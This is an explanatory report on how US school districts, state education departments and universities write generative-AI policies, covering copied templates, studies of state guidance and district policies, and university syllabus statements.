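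Because the policy leaves most decisions to the AI Plan, two districts with the same policy can have very different rules. Demarest Board of Education's *Acceptable Use of Generative AI Plan* (2024) goes through the template's topics one by one, and under the first it says only that teachers at the middle school may occasionally allow AI tools. Monroe Township Public Schools' *Acceptable Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Plan*, last updated in February 2026, lets pupils from kindergarten onward use approved tools under a teacher's direction.

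Monroe's plan combines two templates. The district needed a plan because it had adopted Policy 2365, and it took most of the text from TeachAI, with credit. It added the names of its approved tools, a rule requiring teachers to get parents' permission before requiring any other AI tool, and New Jersey's due process requirements. It also kept, word for word, a sentence from TeachAI's sample that bars teachers from using AI detectors. Policy 2365 lets districts decide how staff investigate suspected cheating, so this significant limit on Monroe's teachers came from a sample that TeachAI had offered as an illustration.

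### Montana's boilerplate

The Montana School Boards Association released model wording in autumn 2025, though no state law required districts to adopt anything. By June 2026, districts in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of the wording to adopt and what to change, according to GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026), a story by Nicole Girten of the Missoulian.

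More detail comes from K12MT, a vendor with an interest in the subject, whose blog encourages Montana districts to take AI policy seriously. K12MT's *Does Your Montana District Need a Formal AI Policy Yet?* explains that the association kept its text broad so boards would not have to rewrite it whenever a company added a feature. Missoula's draft included at least one specific rule, which barred staff from entering student names, grades or other identifying information into AI tools, according to K12MT's *Idaho just made AI policy mandatory for schools*.

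Stevensville's superintendent, Jon Konen, wrote in *Beyond the Book* (Frontier Learning Lab) that the district had considered several new AI policies but put them off to begin with a task force and a book study. Sixteen staff, several parents and two students took part, and the group was to recommend policies to the district. The state-backed Montana Digital Academy helped set up the task force and, according to K12MT, had also worked on the association's boilerplate.

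### What 36 state-level documents have in common

State education departments borrowed text too. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington studied 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Memon helped write Washington State's guidance, one of the documents other states cite most.

The researchers collected every link in the documents and searched the text for the names of organisations, laws and other states. They counted each source once per document. The documents cited 328 sources between them, with a median of 19 each. FERPA appeared in 29 documents, TeachAI and the US Department of Education in 28 each, COPPA in 27 and ISTE in 20. Code.org and Digital Promise, which both helped write the TeachAI toolkit, appeared in 16 each.

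Beyond these, the documents had little in common, and 219 of the 328 sources appeared in only one document. To compare two states, the team divided the number of sources that both cited by the number that either cited. The average was 0.13, or about one source in eight. States in the same census region were no more alike than chance would produce (p = 0.75), which the team tested by randomly shuffling the states' regions 2,000 times.

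A citation count gives a state that lists TeachAI among dozens of links the same weight as Wyoming, which used TeachAI's template word for word, or West Virginia and Utah, which adapted it. Wyoming's principle of reaffirming existing policies, for example, is the second of the seven principles in TeachAI's sample.

States also cited each other. Of 61 such citations, 53 were footnotes, entries in reference lists or links to further resources. In the other eight, a state explicitly credited another for something it had adopted. For example, North Carolina and Ohio built on Washington's "Human–AI–Human" model, and North Dakota built on North Carolina's roadmap for introducing AI. The most cited states had published early: Oregon in August 2023, and North Carolina and Washington in January 2024. California also published early, in September 2023, but only four states cited it.

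In the 22 documents that credited contributors, Memon and colleagues counted 565 people, 49 organisations and 30 general descriptions such as "a writing team". Of the 491 people with a stated employer, 43 per cent worked for school districts or schools, 28 per cent for the state education department and only 8 per cent for nonprofits. Teachers were among the contributors in 15 states and students in five. No state credited parents, although 83 per cent of the documents discussed families as having a stake. Fourteen documents had no credits, so some parents may have helped without being credited.

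The team then tested whether a state's circumstances predicted what its guidance covered. States with more rural residents, English learners or pupils with disabilities were no more likely to discuss those groups. Broadband access, school spending and the share of Democrats in the legislature made no significant difference either. The exception was Native American pupils, whose median share of enrolment was 10.3 per cent in states that discussed tribal communities in their guidance and 0.4 per cent in the rest.

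These null results are weaker than they may appear, because the sample was small for such tests and the researchers recorded only whether a document mentioned a topic, not what it recommended. States that discussed rural or underserved pupils had more Democratic legislatures, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Coverage of privacy, cheating and bias varied too little to test, since 35 of the 36 documents covered each.

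### How to measure copied text

Memon and colleagues also looked for unacknowledged copying. In one method, they counted the runs of ten consecutive words that appeared in more than one document, and found 6,239. The runs overlap, so a copied passage of 30 words produces 21 of them, and the number of separate borrowings must be much smaller.

The other method can catch a sentence even after someone has changed a few words. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Identical sentences score 1. The team treated a score of 0.80 as a close paraphrase and 0.98 as practically verbatim. They found 88 shared sentences that scored 0.98 or higher.

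Neither method shows who copied whom. If two documents share a sentence, either could have copied it from the other, or both could have copied it from another source. Documents also match when they quote the same law or official definition.

The plans of two New Jersey districts, Demarest and Monroe, open with the same two sentences, which probably came from the company Strauss Esmay. Both plans call the policy "Policy Guide 2365", and "Policy Guide" is the heading on the company's blank template. The districts could therefore have the same wording without having seen each other's plans. The source of another shared phrase is less clear. The NEA's sample policy of June 2025 describes a future that "demands adaptability, critical thinking, and increased digital literacy". Berlin Township's policy, published a year later, has almost the same words, with "requires" in place of "demands". The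 board may have used the union's sample, or both documents may draw on an older text.

Dates, credits and leftover template text help show which document copied from which. Wyoming's guidance is from 2024, after the TeachAI toolkit, and Monroe credits its source. Hopewell Valley's adopted policy still contains an instruction to select options, which makes sense only in a template, so the template came first. Even when the direction is clear, differences between versions can mislead. TeachAI's current sample has teachers decide how to use AI "with input from students and families", and Monroe's plan lacks those words. Monroe may have cut them, or TeachAI may have added them after January 2024, the date of the copy Monroe used.

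### Rival templates in 2026

The early templates assumed that schools would use AI and needed rules for it. By 2026, groups that wanted to keep AI out of classrooms were writing templates too. *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, would bar students from using such products except in limited cases, such as disability accommodations, a health provider's written statement that a student needs the product, or a written exemption where a curriculum strictly requires it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, from the conservative parents' group Moms for Liberty, puts parental rights and student privacy first among its purposes.

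Teachers' unions disagreed with each other about AI. NEA's *Sample School Board Policy on AI Issues* (2025) commits a district to "innovative" education and recognises AI's potential. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, an NEA affiliate with 117,000 members, wants a moratorium on all generative AI products for students up to the end of high school. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit*, issued in November 2026, describes AI literacy as "a Trojan Horse" for privatisation and standardisation.

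The toolkit gives local unions three sample resolutions, one for a moratorium, one for a policy on approving and using AI, and one for both. It also includes a complete sample district policy, which a local union can still propose if its school committee rejects the moratorium.

It also offers a way around the board's usual process. A sample letter asks the district for its AI policies and a list of every AI program in use, and other samples demand negotiations and propose contract language. According to a handout from the Somerville Educators' Union, Massachusetts law requires employers to bargain over AI. If that is right, a union could win contract limits on AI that the school committee could not change on its own.

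The main alternative in the state is guidance that Massachusetts DESE, the education department, developed with ISTE+ASCD, the successor to one of TeachAI's founding organisations. The union's side has borrowed from it too, as the Somerville handout takes its definition of AI from the department. At the end of November 2026, Shaleen Title, director of the Parabola Center, presented another sample policy, intended to help school communities vet AI products. Wintersmith and Rath (2026), in *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*, interviewed her for the Boston broadcaster GBH. Vetting comes before any question about homework because it determines which products reach students.

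### Whether copying served districts well

The practical case for copying is strong. A district of 1,300 pupils has no reason to pay a lawyer to define generative AI when its association has already done so. Standard text is also more likely to cite state law correctly, and a district that copies it is less likely to leave out due process or parental consent. Cities and universities also saw the value of shared wording. Cities shared templates through the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, and universities gave instructors sample syllabus statements.

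Poor fit is the more visible problem. The leftover instructions in two of the New Jersey policies suggest that nobody read the final version closely, though they probably did no harm. Poor fit matters more when a board adopts a policy that depends on a local plan and no plan follows, because students and teachers then can't learn from the policy what they may do. Memon and colleagues worry that relying heavily on the same few organisations could also make state guidance less responsive to local needs. Their null results are consistent with that, but a state could also ignore its rural schools in guidance it wrote itself.

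Outside influence is harder to judge. Policy services depend on their client districts, and school boards' associations depend on their member boards, so both have reason to supply text that boards will find safe and easy to pass. Unions depend on their members, and the Massachusetts toolkit lists job security among its aims. TeachAI attracts the most suspicion. Code.org staffs and runs it, and technology companies fund Code.org, as Memon and colleagues note, citing Natasha Singer's book *Coding Kids*. TeachAI's advisers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

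TeachAI's sample policy contains clauses that would be unusual in a sales document. It prohibits entering personal data into unauthorised tools, forbids using AI to monitor teachers and rejects AI detectors, which are themselves a commercial product. If the companies had an influence, it is easier to find in the sample's first principle, "We use AI to help all of our students achieve their educational goals". A committee that starts from this principle has already decided to use AI, and Fairplay and the Massachusetts union want boards to debate whether to do so.

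## What school policies allow, require and forbid

School AI policies tend to have much the same clauses, whoever supplied the wording. They define AI, list what pupils may do with it and specify who can give permission. They also cover disclosure, age, approved products, personal data, staff and penalties. Small differences in wording can determine whether a pupil has broken a rule.

### The usual clauses

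Los Angeles Unified added AI to its acceptable use policy in October 2023, two weeks after the previous revision. The *Responsible Use Policy (RUP) for District Computer and Network Systems* (2023) covers AI "including, but not limited to, generative AI tools". Read literally, that includes predictive text and spam filters. New York City's restrictions of September 2026 apply only to generative AI, which New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* defines as AI that creates new content in response to a user's instructions.

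A broad definition of AI can cover tools that pupils with disabilities rely on. Epicenter NYC described a first grader with illegible handwriting who writes on a digital keyboard that uses AI to predict words. His special education consultant, Jenn Choi, could not see where the keyboard fitted into the guidance New York issued in March 2026. City officials told Epicenter NYC that they regarded assistive technology, such as speech-to-text software, as separate from AI and would permit it, although much speech-to-text software also runs on AI.

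Lists of permitted uses are usually short. Orange County Public Schools in Florida lets students use AI for research but forbids them to submit graded assignments produced by AI, as Mills Rodrigo reported in *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (2026). A student who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the essay alone is doing something between the permitted use and the forbidden one.

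A policy's permission clause often determines whether students may use AI, and its default matters most when a teacher has not mentioned AI. Under conditional permission, students may use AI only when the teacher allows it, so they may not use it if the teacher says nothing. *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use* (Washington, 2026) describes a policy the Florida district adopted in April 2026 that lets teachers prohibit or limit AI on any assignment. That wording appears to let students use AI unless a teacher objects, except on standardised tests, where they need a documented exception.

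A disclosure rule requires people to report that they used AI. Under the *Academic Integrity* policy in Connetquot, a New York district, any use by students or teachers "must be disclosed and explained". Los Angeles students promise to "properly cite all sources including when using AI". They can satisfy that rule by naming the chatbot, while Connetquot also requires an account of what the chatbot did. It is unclear what a Los Angeles student should cite if a chatbot only corrected some commas.

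Age limits often follow the AI companies' own terms. Chicago Public Schools' *AI General Guidance for All Stakeholders* lists the limits for each product. Students aged 13 to 17 need a parent's consent to use ChatGPT, and nobody under 18 may use Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Houston's school district sets its own cutoff at 14. Younger students may use pre-approved tools in class under supervision, and older students may use approved tools if both a parent and the teacher agree.

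School districts handle parental consent differently. In Los Angeles, one parent signature covered the whole responsible use policy, including internet access, passwords, lost laptops and AI. Guidelines from April 2024 added consent for specific apps. Chicago lets parents opt their children out of particular AI tools. If a parent doesn't respond, the child can use the tool under an opt-out rule but not under a consent rule.

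An approved-tools list names the AI products that an institution has checked and allows. The list in Manchester, New Hampshire, consists of SchoolAI, Khan Academy's Khanmigo and Canva (WZID's *Manchester School District committee backs updated AI policy*). Approval generally concerns privacy and security. Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Educators and Staff* warns that products in the district's catalogue may not meet its academic standards for bias or output quality. New York officials conceded that their ten-step review didn't test for bias or classroom effectiveness (Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*).

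Lists also go out of date when companies add features. Naveed Hasan, who sits on a data privacy working group at New York's education department, said the department's Microsoft 365 contract did not originally include chatbots but now does (Amsterdam News, 2026).

Los Angeles has the strictest wording for students on personal data: "I will not include personal information about myself or others in prompts". It makes no exception for approved tools, so a student could not ask a chatbot to improve a personal essay for a college application. New York and Chicago allow personal information in district-approved products.

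Rules for staff differ most on grading. Beverly Hills, California, prohibits teachers from using AI to grade work, assign scores or write final evaluative comments. Boston's draft policy of May 2026 would only stop AI from being the "sole basis" for a grade. In Falls Church, Virginia, the school board gave first-reading approval in June 2026 to a requirement that grading, discipline and placement "rest substantially on human judgment" (The Falls Church Independent's *F.C.C. School Board Hones New AI Policies Toward 'Human Judgment'*). A teacher who asks a chatbot for a grade, reads the essay and then adjusts the grade slightly would probably break the Beverly Hills rule but comply with Boston's.

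Most penalties come from older rules. Los Angeles lists restricted access, suspension, expulsion and criminal prosecution as penalties for misusing its devices and networks, and these now cover misuse of AI too. Chicago mentions warnings and loss of access. Taliaferro County, a Georgia district with 177 students, wrote a three-strike system for AI violations, according to *District & School AI Policies*, a survey by the education technology company Playlab.

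### A study of 122 districts and schools

Britten (2026), in *Study*, sorted the policies of 122 districts and individual schools in 38 states into five levels, using public board policies, acceptable use policies, handbooks and websites. The table gives each level's share and the count calculated from it. The last column shows how each level would treat a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot to outline an essay, writes it herself and then has the chatbot correct her grammar.

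| Level | Main features | Share of the 122 | The 15-year-old's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI encouraged | Teaches AI, supplies tools and gives open access | 3.3% (4) | Allowed, probably with a chatbot from the school |
| 2. Guided integration | Formal framework that defines approved uses | 27.9% (34) | Allowed if the framework approves outlining and editing |
| 3. Teacher decides | AI only with the teacher's explicit permission, and with credit | 44.3% (54) | A breach unless the teacher allowed both uses and she credits them |
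| 4. Restrictive | Tight limits or teacher permission; vetted tools only; emphasis on penalties | 17.2% (21) | A breach without permission, and also with permission if the chatbot is not an approved one |
| 5. Prohibited | No authorised student use; discipline or a zero | 7.4% (9) | A breach |

Schools can have different rules for using AI to outline and using it to correct grammar. If a teacher at a Level 3 school has allowed AI "for editing", a student may use it to fix commas but not to suggest a structure. A Level 2 framework might allow both. In April 2026, New York City's chief academic officer, Miatheresa Pate, cited feedback on drafts and help with structure as examples of acceptable use, although the city never included them in its formal guidance.

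What a complete ban forbids depends largely on how it defines AI. A student whose word processor offers to rewrite a sentence may be using generative AI without opening a chatbot, and a policy that treats all AI use as plagiarism could cover that. Even at a Level 1 school, a teacher testing whether students can plan an essay would have good reason to object to an AI-generated outline.

Britten's percentages do not estimate what American districts do in general, because the 122, which she calls a "structured sample", are not a random sample. An individual school counts as much as a district with hundreds of schools. A search for published policies also leaves out districts that have none.

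The state figures are based on very few cases, with 122 organisations across 38 states, or about three per state. Texas's average level of 5.0 means that every Texas organisation in the sample banned AI. Yet Houston, one of the country's largest districts, published a guidebook in 2024 that lets students use approved tools.

The levels also overlap. Britten's definitions of Levels 3 and 4 both include AI use that depends on a teacher's permission. Houston's rule for students over 14 has the permission and approved tools of Level 4, but the guidebook also teaches AI literacy and sets out principles, as a Level 2 framework would. Two people could reasonably code Houston's policy differently, and Britten does not report how many people coded each policy or how often they agreed. Levels 3 and 4 together make up 61.5 per cent of the sample, so some miscoding between them would not change her broad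 finding that most of these districts leave much of the decision to teachers.

She also writes in her summary that "nearly 30%" of the organisations restrict or prohibit AI. The "nearly 25%" she gives elsewhere in the article is more accurate, because the two relevant levels add up to 24.6 per cent.

Only 15.6 per cent of the organisations cite state guidance in their policies, although 63 per cent are in states that have published some. Britten reads this as a sign that state advice isn't reaching districts. If all the citing organisations are in states with guidance, about a quarter of those that could have cited it did. The states' influence is probably larger than these figures suggest, since counting citations misses wording that boards copied without credit.

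Students are the main audience of 65 per cent of the documents, and another 22 per cent address students and staff together. Only one organisation has a policy mainly for staff.

### New York and Los Angeles

By contrast, most of the entries in New York City's March 2026 guidance concerned staff. The guidance sorted uses into traffic-light categories. Red covered grading, discipline, counselling, monitoring behaviour and writing plans for pupils with disabilities. Green covered lesson ideas, scheduling and routine messages. Student use was yellow, and the only sentence permitting it, quoted in BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers*, allowed it for "research, exploration, and creative projects" with guidance from an educator.

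The city had not decided whether students could use AI for homework or use personal chatbot accounts. It had not yet issued advice for different grades or on academic integrity. Parents told Epicenter NYC that the text was too vague to comment on. An article published by the National Education Policy Center, at the University of Colorado, called it "a procurement document" and objected that students already carried a device in their pockets that could do their homework undetected.

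The city received about 6,000 comments, by Playlab's count. A petition for a two-year pause grew from about 1,500 signatures in March to more than 3,000. Officials had promised a fuller playbook in June, but on 24 June they delayed it. On 2 September, the NYC Mayor's Office announced a much stricter policy in place of the playbook, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

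For the 2026–27 school year, the city's schools may not use software with student-facing generative AI in classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, a rule that affects nearly 600,000 pupils. Companion chatbots, which offer students emotional support, are banned in every grade. High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on AI, and up to 50,000 of them can join one of five pilots. In the pilots, students use Quill, a reading and writing program, for only 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a maths program, for only 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework.

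The policy also lets students on career courses use some AI tools under supervision. It exempts assistive technology in a disabled pupil's plan, which partly answers Choi's question. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work.

Under the new policy, a 15-year-old in New York cannot outline her essay with a chatbot at school unless her class is in a suitable pilot or course. The policy has no general rule for what she does at home on her own phone, which the March guidance also left open.

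The Los Angeles school district's 2023 policy applied to district devices anywhere and to private devices on the district's network, but not to a private phone on another connection. Children under 13 promised not to use AI tools. Dale notes that even after the September 2026 moratorium, the district had no policy against using AI for schoolwork on personal devices. A teacher can still forbid chatbots for a particular essay, so whether a student may use one depends more on the teacher than on the moratorium.

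*How Are School Districts in California Responding to ChatGPT*, a conference paper presented in Los Angeles in April 2026, found that five large California districts, including Los Angeles, were moving from bans towards support for teaching. The Los Angeles district went the other way with its block five months later, so a study of policy documents can go out of date within a school year.

### Chicago and Boston

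Chicago Public Schools published its AI guidebook in 2024 and has revised it several times. It suggests that students use AI for practice questions, study guides and immediate feedback on first drafts (Chicago Public Schools). But *Student Access to Generative AI*, the district's document for teachers, states that students "do not currently have direct access to generative AI at school", because the main AI companies' safeguards fall short of the district's expectations. Teachers can operate a chatbot while the class watches. In one suggested activity, the teacher has a chatbot play a character from a novel and types in the students' interview questions.

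A student who read only the advice for students could reasonably think the district wanted her to use AI on her draft. Which chatbot she could use depended on her age, and the approved list did not include ChatGPT or Claude.

In November 2026 Chicago was blocking generative AI on student accounts, while Google threatened to cut off search for schools that disabled its AI, according to CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account*. A rule against direct student access to AI is hard to enforce when the search engine shows AI answers by default. On 3 December the district's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, told a board committee that his office would test a filter to remove AI summaries from Google Search and then apply it across the district. He was also looking at other search engines, as Kelleher reported in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (2026).

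Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parents' group, asked Chicago school board candidates to pledge support for a three-year ban on AI that would cover teachers as well as students (Koumpilova (2026), in *Should Chicago’s school board ban AI for three years*). Half of the candidates on the ballot agreed, according to Mills Rodrigo.

Boston moved from advice towards binding rules while it expanded AI teaching. Its 2023 guidance, updated in 2025 after feedback from more than 500 people, left AI use to teachers as a "case-by-case decision". The draft policy of May 2026 would ban unapproved tools and prohibit staff and students from entering student data into them. It would also forbid deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) of real people without their explicit consent. Hoodline's *Boston Schools Move To Crush AI Deepfake Bullying With Tough New Rules* (2026) reported that the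 School Committee planned to vote in June.

The city had already announced in March that it wanted every high school student to become proficient with AI. In August it trained 25 secondary school teachers to lead AI projects in their schools (City of Boston's *Boston and Boston Public Schools Launch Inaugural Cohort*). Under the 2025 guidance, the 15-year-old in Boston would have to ask her teacher, much as in Britten's Level 3, and the draft would add a check on the product.

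### Pupils' records in teachers' hands

In most of the districts Britten was working with in 2026, the greater risks had come from adults. Staff had uploaded copyrighted curriculum to personal chatbot accounts. Some had shared evaluations and individualised education programs, the legal plans that set out support for pupils with disabilities, without removing details that identified the child. A policy about cheating would not have covered either problem. Britten does not count these incidents, and districts that seek advice may have more of them than others.

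A teacher who pastes a child's psychological evaluation into a personal account also does a different kind of harm from a student who hands in a chatbot's essay. The school can set another essay, but it cannot be sure of getting the evaluation back, and the child had no say in sharing it.

Chicago has one of the more complete clauses on data privacy. Staff may use only approved AI products, and may enter student records only into those with a data privacy agreement. The district advises staff to switch off chat history and the setting that lets a company train its AI on their conversations. Staff who are unsure whether information is confidential can ask a manager or call the IT desk. New York's March guidance barred staff from putting students' personal information into unapproved products, and its September policy kept the requirement to use approved ones.

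These rules depend on teachers knowing which products are approved. New York City's school staff can look up tools on a website with their work login. In March, the city was still promising a public list, and under the September policy parents had to ask the principal which tools their school used.

### Whether a ban only delays the decision

Britten calls prohibition "a holding pattern". She argues that many districts ban AI because they are unsure what else to do, and that students with smartphones can use it at any hour anyway. She accepts that some districts have deliberately limited AI for teaching reasons, but her coding cannot distinguish these districts from undecided ones because both can use the same wording.

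Los Angeles fits her description fairly well, since it imposed its block while still reviewing safeguards. But a district can also put off a decision by allowing AI. In August 2025 the Miami-Dade school board told its superintendent to develop guidance that teachers could apply to particular assignments. A year later, Mills Rodrigo could find no public rules, though the district had given high school students Google's Gemini.

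Beverly Hills is a better example of a considered limit. Its school board voted unanimously on 14 July 2026 for a policy that sets out what pupils do at each stage. Children up to second grade get no device of their own and mostly encounter technology in assessments and teacher-led lessons. From third to fifth grade, pupils learn the fundamentals of AI but still write by hand and do maths on paper. In grades six to eight, they have annual lessons in AI literacy. Older students use technology for advanced work and career preparation, according to MyNewsLA's *Beverly Hills Schools Approve AI, Technology Framework* (2026).

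The board's president, Judy Manouchehri, called these "deliberate and appropriate limitations". The policy restricts screens more than AI, so it is not quite the opposite of the bans Britten criticises. But it shows that a board can decide what young children should learn first without waiting to see how the technology develops. Other districts set narrower limits that summer. Katy, near Houston, banned generative AI tools up to sixth grade, and Haddonfield, New Jersey, banned them up to second grade.

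Britten's point about smartphones is strongest for teenagers. Six-year-olds are less likely to have phones and have no essays to hand in, so a school's limits cover more of their contact with AI.

Jean-Claude Brizard, the head of Digital Promise, objected to New York's moratorium because students have unequal access to AI at home (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, 2026). This is a serious drawback if early practice matters, but nobody has shown that a child who starts using AI at 14 stays behind one who started at nine.

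The evidence of harm to young children is thin too. Epicenter NYC cited a 2024 study in which German college students who researched a question with ChatGPT gave weaker reasons for their conclusions than those who used Google. Findings about adults doing research are a poor guide to how AI affects seven-year-olds learning to read. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits".

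New York's moratorium is partly a choice to treat younger pupils differently, for which the city gave a reason, and partly a delay, since it has a one-year term. Kelly Clancy, founder of Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, objected that the high school pilots would begin before the city had a framework for them. A coalition of parents, students, educators and others is to assess both the moratorium and the pilots and report in April 2027. So far the district has described only a "limited" evaluation plan, which covers the pilots but not the moratorium.

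## How universities left the decision to each instructor

Universities usually let central offices decide which AI products could hold university data and let each instructor decide what students could do with AI in a course. Many school districts also left decisions to teachers, but a board policy or the district's web filter limited those teachers' choices. University instructors could often choose anything from banning AI completely to requiring it for an assignment.

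Texas Tech University's *AI syllabus statements* lets instructors set the permitted, prohibited and required uses of AI for their own courses, but they must not ask students to put confidential or otherwise protected information into an outside AI tool. Instructors who require an AI tool should name it in the syllabus and offer an alternative to students who can't reasonably use it.

The University of Texas at Austin saw no need for a new central rule on coursework. According to its *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning*, university policy already prohibited students from claiming credit for work they had not done. The university's teaching centre recommends that instructors decide whether AI suits their teaching aims and state their decision in the syllabus.

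### Why instructors kept the decision

American universities understand academic freedom to give instructors wide control over how they teach. The AAUP's 1966 statement gives faculty primary responsibility for methods of instruction, and a rule on drafting with a chatbot is partly a rule about method. An administrator who banned AI from every course would therefore have been overriding the faculty's authority over teaching methods.

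Disciplines also test different things. The draft in a writing course is the evidence that a student has learned to write, while a short computer program in a biology course may only be a means of analysing data. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) quotes a statement in which the University of California, Irvine gave this kind of reason for leaving the decision to its faculty.

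Syllabi show the same difference between tasks. Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed more than 31,000 syllabi from 2021 to 2025 at a large public university in Texas. According to *Faculty Moving Away From Outright Bans on AI, Study Finds*, 79 per cent of the AI policies that mentioned drafting or revising banned AI for that work. The figure was 65 per cent for reasoning and problem-solving, 20 per cent for coding and technical work, and 17 per cent for editing or proofreading. The syllabi come from only one university, but any single rule there would have contradicted what many of its instructors wanted.

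### The 50 flagship universities

In *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, LaFrance (2026) examined the leading public university in each American state, collecting documents in January 2025 and updating the collection that August. The collection contained about 400 items, or roughly eight per university. About half were rules or formal guidance, and the rest were supporting material such as teaching-centre pages.

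| What the university's documents contained | Universities, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Instructor decides on AI use in the course | 50 |
| A mention of bias or fairness | 49 |
| Guidance on data or approved tools | 46 |
| Sample syllabus statements | 44 |
| Separate AI guidance, usually from the IT department | 42 |
| Disclosure of AI use recommended | 34 |
| Rules or advice on AI in research | 33 |
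| A mention of equity, access or accommodations | 19 |
| AI named in the academic integrity code | 17 |
| Disclosure of AI use required | 15 |

At the 33 universities whose integrity codes do not mention AI, a misconduct case depends on broader wording about unauthorised assistance, and therefore on what the syllabus allows.

Universities gave firmer central direction on data, but it was usually still advisory. Of the 46 universities with guidance on data or tools, 39 recommended approved tools and seven required them in certain settings. Some universities also limited AI outside ordinary courses. The University of Georgia's Graduate School, for example, restricts its use in theses and dissertations unless a student has explicit approval.

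Some universities chose not to write a comprehensive policy. The University of Idaho recommended that it "create and maintain guidance" and advised against a specific AI policy. This approach avoids a formal rule that new software could soon make obsolete, but it leaves more for each instructor to work out.

LaFrance coded the documents alone and reports no check by a second coder. LaFrance used ChatGPT 5.1 to suggest other interpretations and help refine the categories, and checked its suggestions against the original documents. The simpler counts, such as whether a university supplied sample statements, are probably reliable. Classifying a university's general attitude takes more judgement. LaFrance classified 32 universities as balanced, ten as focused on innovation and eight as restrictive.

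In one passage, LaFrance describes the 34 universities as recommending disclosure or leaving the matter to instructors, so fewer than 34 may have recommended it. The study also covers only public documents, which instructors may ignore.

LaFrance attributes the shared pattern partly to the pressures on public flagships, which answer to state governments and have to protect data while respecting faculty authority. LaFrance cannot test that explanation because the sample includes no private universities. Stanford, which is private, also lets instructors set the rule. Faculty control over teaching is a simpler explanation that applies to both public and private universities.

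### Earlier counts and other countries

The surveys of 2023 and early 2024 are now mainly useful as history. Researchers often checked whether a university had published anything at all. According to Times Higher Education, Benjamin Moorhouse and colleagues found that only 23 of the world's top 50 universities had public guidelines for instructors on AI in assessments. Dabis and Csáki, in *AI and ethics*, looked at the first responses of 30 leading universities between May and July 2023. Wang and colleagues found that 57 of 104 top American universities left the decision to individual instructors.

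In a second paper, *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of the ten highest-ranked universities in each of six world regions until 20 January 2024. Of the 60 universities, 41 had published relevant documents. The team analysed 40 of these, leaving out one university whose website it could not use properly. All 40 discussed academic integrity, and 36 stressed the need to communicate AI rules clearly.

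Only nine of the 40 universities studied by Jin and colleagues explicitly made faculty responsible for setting rules in their courses, including the University of Pennsylvania and ETH Zurich in Switzerland. The other 31 did not necessarily decide centrally, because the researchers counted stated duties and did not ask who made each decision. The sample also favours rich, highly ranked institutions and includes only three from Latin America and four from Asia.

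Parker, Loper and colleagues (2025) conducted a larger comparison of 343 universities in five countries. According to Poudyal's *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), they found that instructor discretion was widespread, but that the reasons and the amount of detail varied by region. The American arrangement is therefore not unusual, though American universities did not necessarily inspire the others.

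In *Beyond Detection*, Díaz, Linio and colleagues (2026) at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid counted themes in 91 university policies from nine countries. They found conditional permission in 42 policies, delegation to instructors in 30 and "total prohibition" in 14. About 26 per cent named ChatGPT, and these policies may become outdated as students move to other products. Seventy-five of the policies were American, so the count gives little information about the other eight countries.

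Díaz and colleagues counted 14 prohibitions, but probably fewer than 14 universities banned AI. A policy could receive several labels, and a ban may have been only one of the options that a university offered its instructors. When they sorted each university by its main position, they put ten in a "restrictive" group, and even that included universities that merely offered a "no AI" option or treated unauthorised use as misconduct.

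Díaz and colleagues in Madrid found data protection in only 13 of the 91 policies, while LaFrance found guidance on data or tools at 46 of 50 universities. The results probably differ because LaFrance searched IT pages as well as teaching pages, and Díaz's team used an existing collection kept by a university teaching centre. A study limited to teaching policies can easily miss guidance on data and tools, which the central university controls.

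By 2025, every flagship university had addressed AI, so it was more useful to ask which tasks the rules allowed. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) reported that, in the Texas syllabi Chirikov studied, instructors eased the severe rules that followed ChatGPT's release and allowed AI for particular tasks, except in the arts and humanities.

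Formal policies remained much rarer beyond the leading universities. A 2025 UNESCO survey found that only 19 per cent of higher education institutions worldwide had one, according to Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*. Illingworth's *What UK university AI policies actually do*, published in May 2026, reports that two in five British universities had no AI policy that a student could easily find online.

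### How to write a syllabus statement

Most universities that supply sample statements offer several options, often three. The University of Arkansas labels its options prohibited, restricted and unrestricted. The University of Michigan's options let an instructor prohibit AI, allow it with disclosure or encourage it.

The wording in the table comes from *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), a survey in which instructors chose the description that best matched their course.

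| Option | Wording | What the instructor still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI forbidden | "not allowed for any activities or assignments in this course" | Whether grammar checkers and built-in writing help count |
| Allowed with conditions | "allowed for specific activities or assignments designated by the instructor" | Which activities, and what the student must disclose |
| Allowed freely | "permitted for activities and assignments in this course" | How much of the work must be the student's own |

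Of the faculty who answered the survey, 83.3 per cent allowed AI under certain conditions, 16.7 per cent forbade it and none chose the freest option, which still required students to credit AI-generated content. A dozen people could produce those percentages, so they are weak evidence about data science teaching in general.

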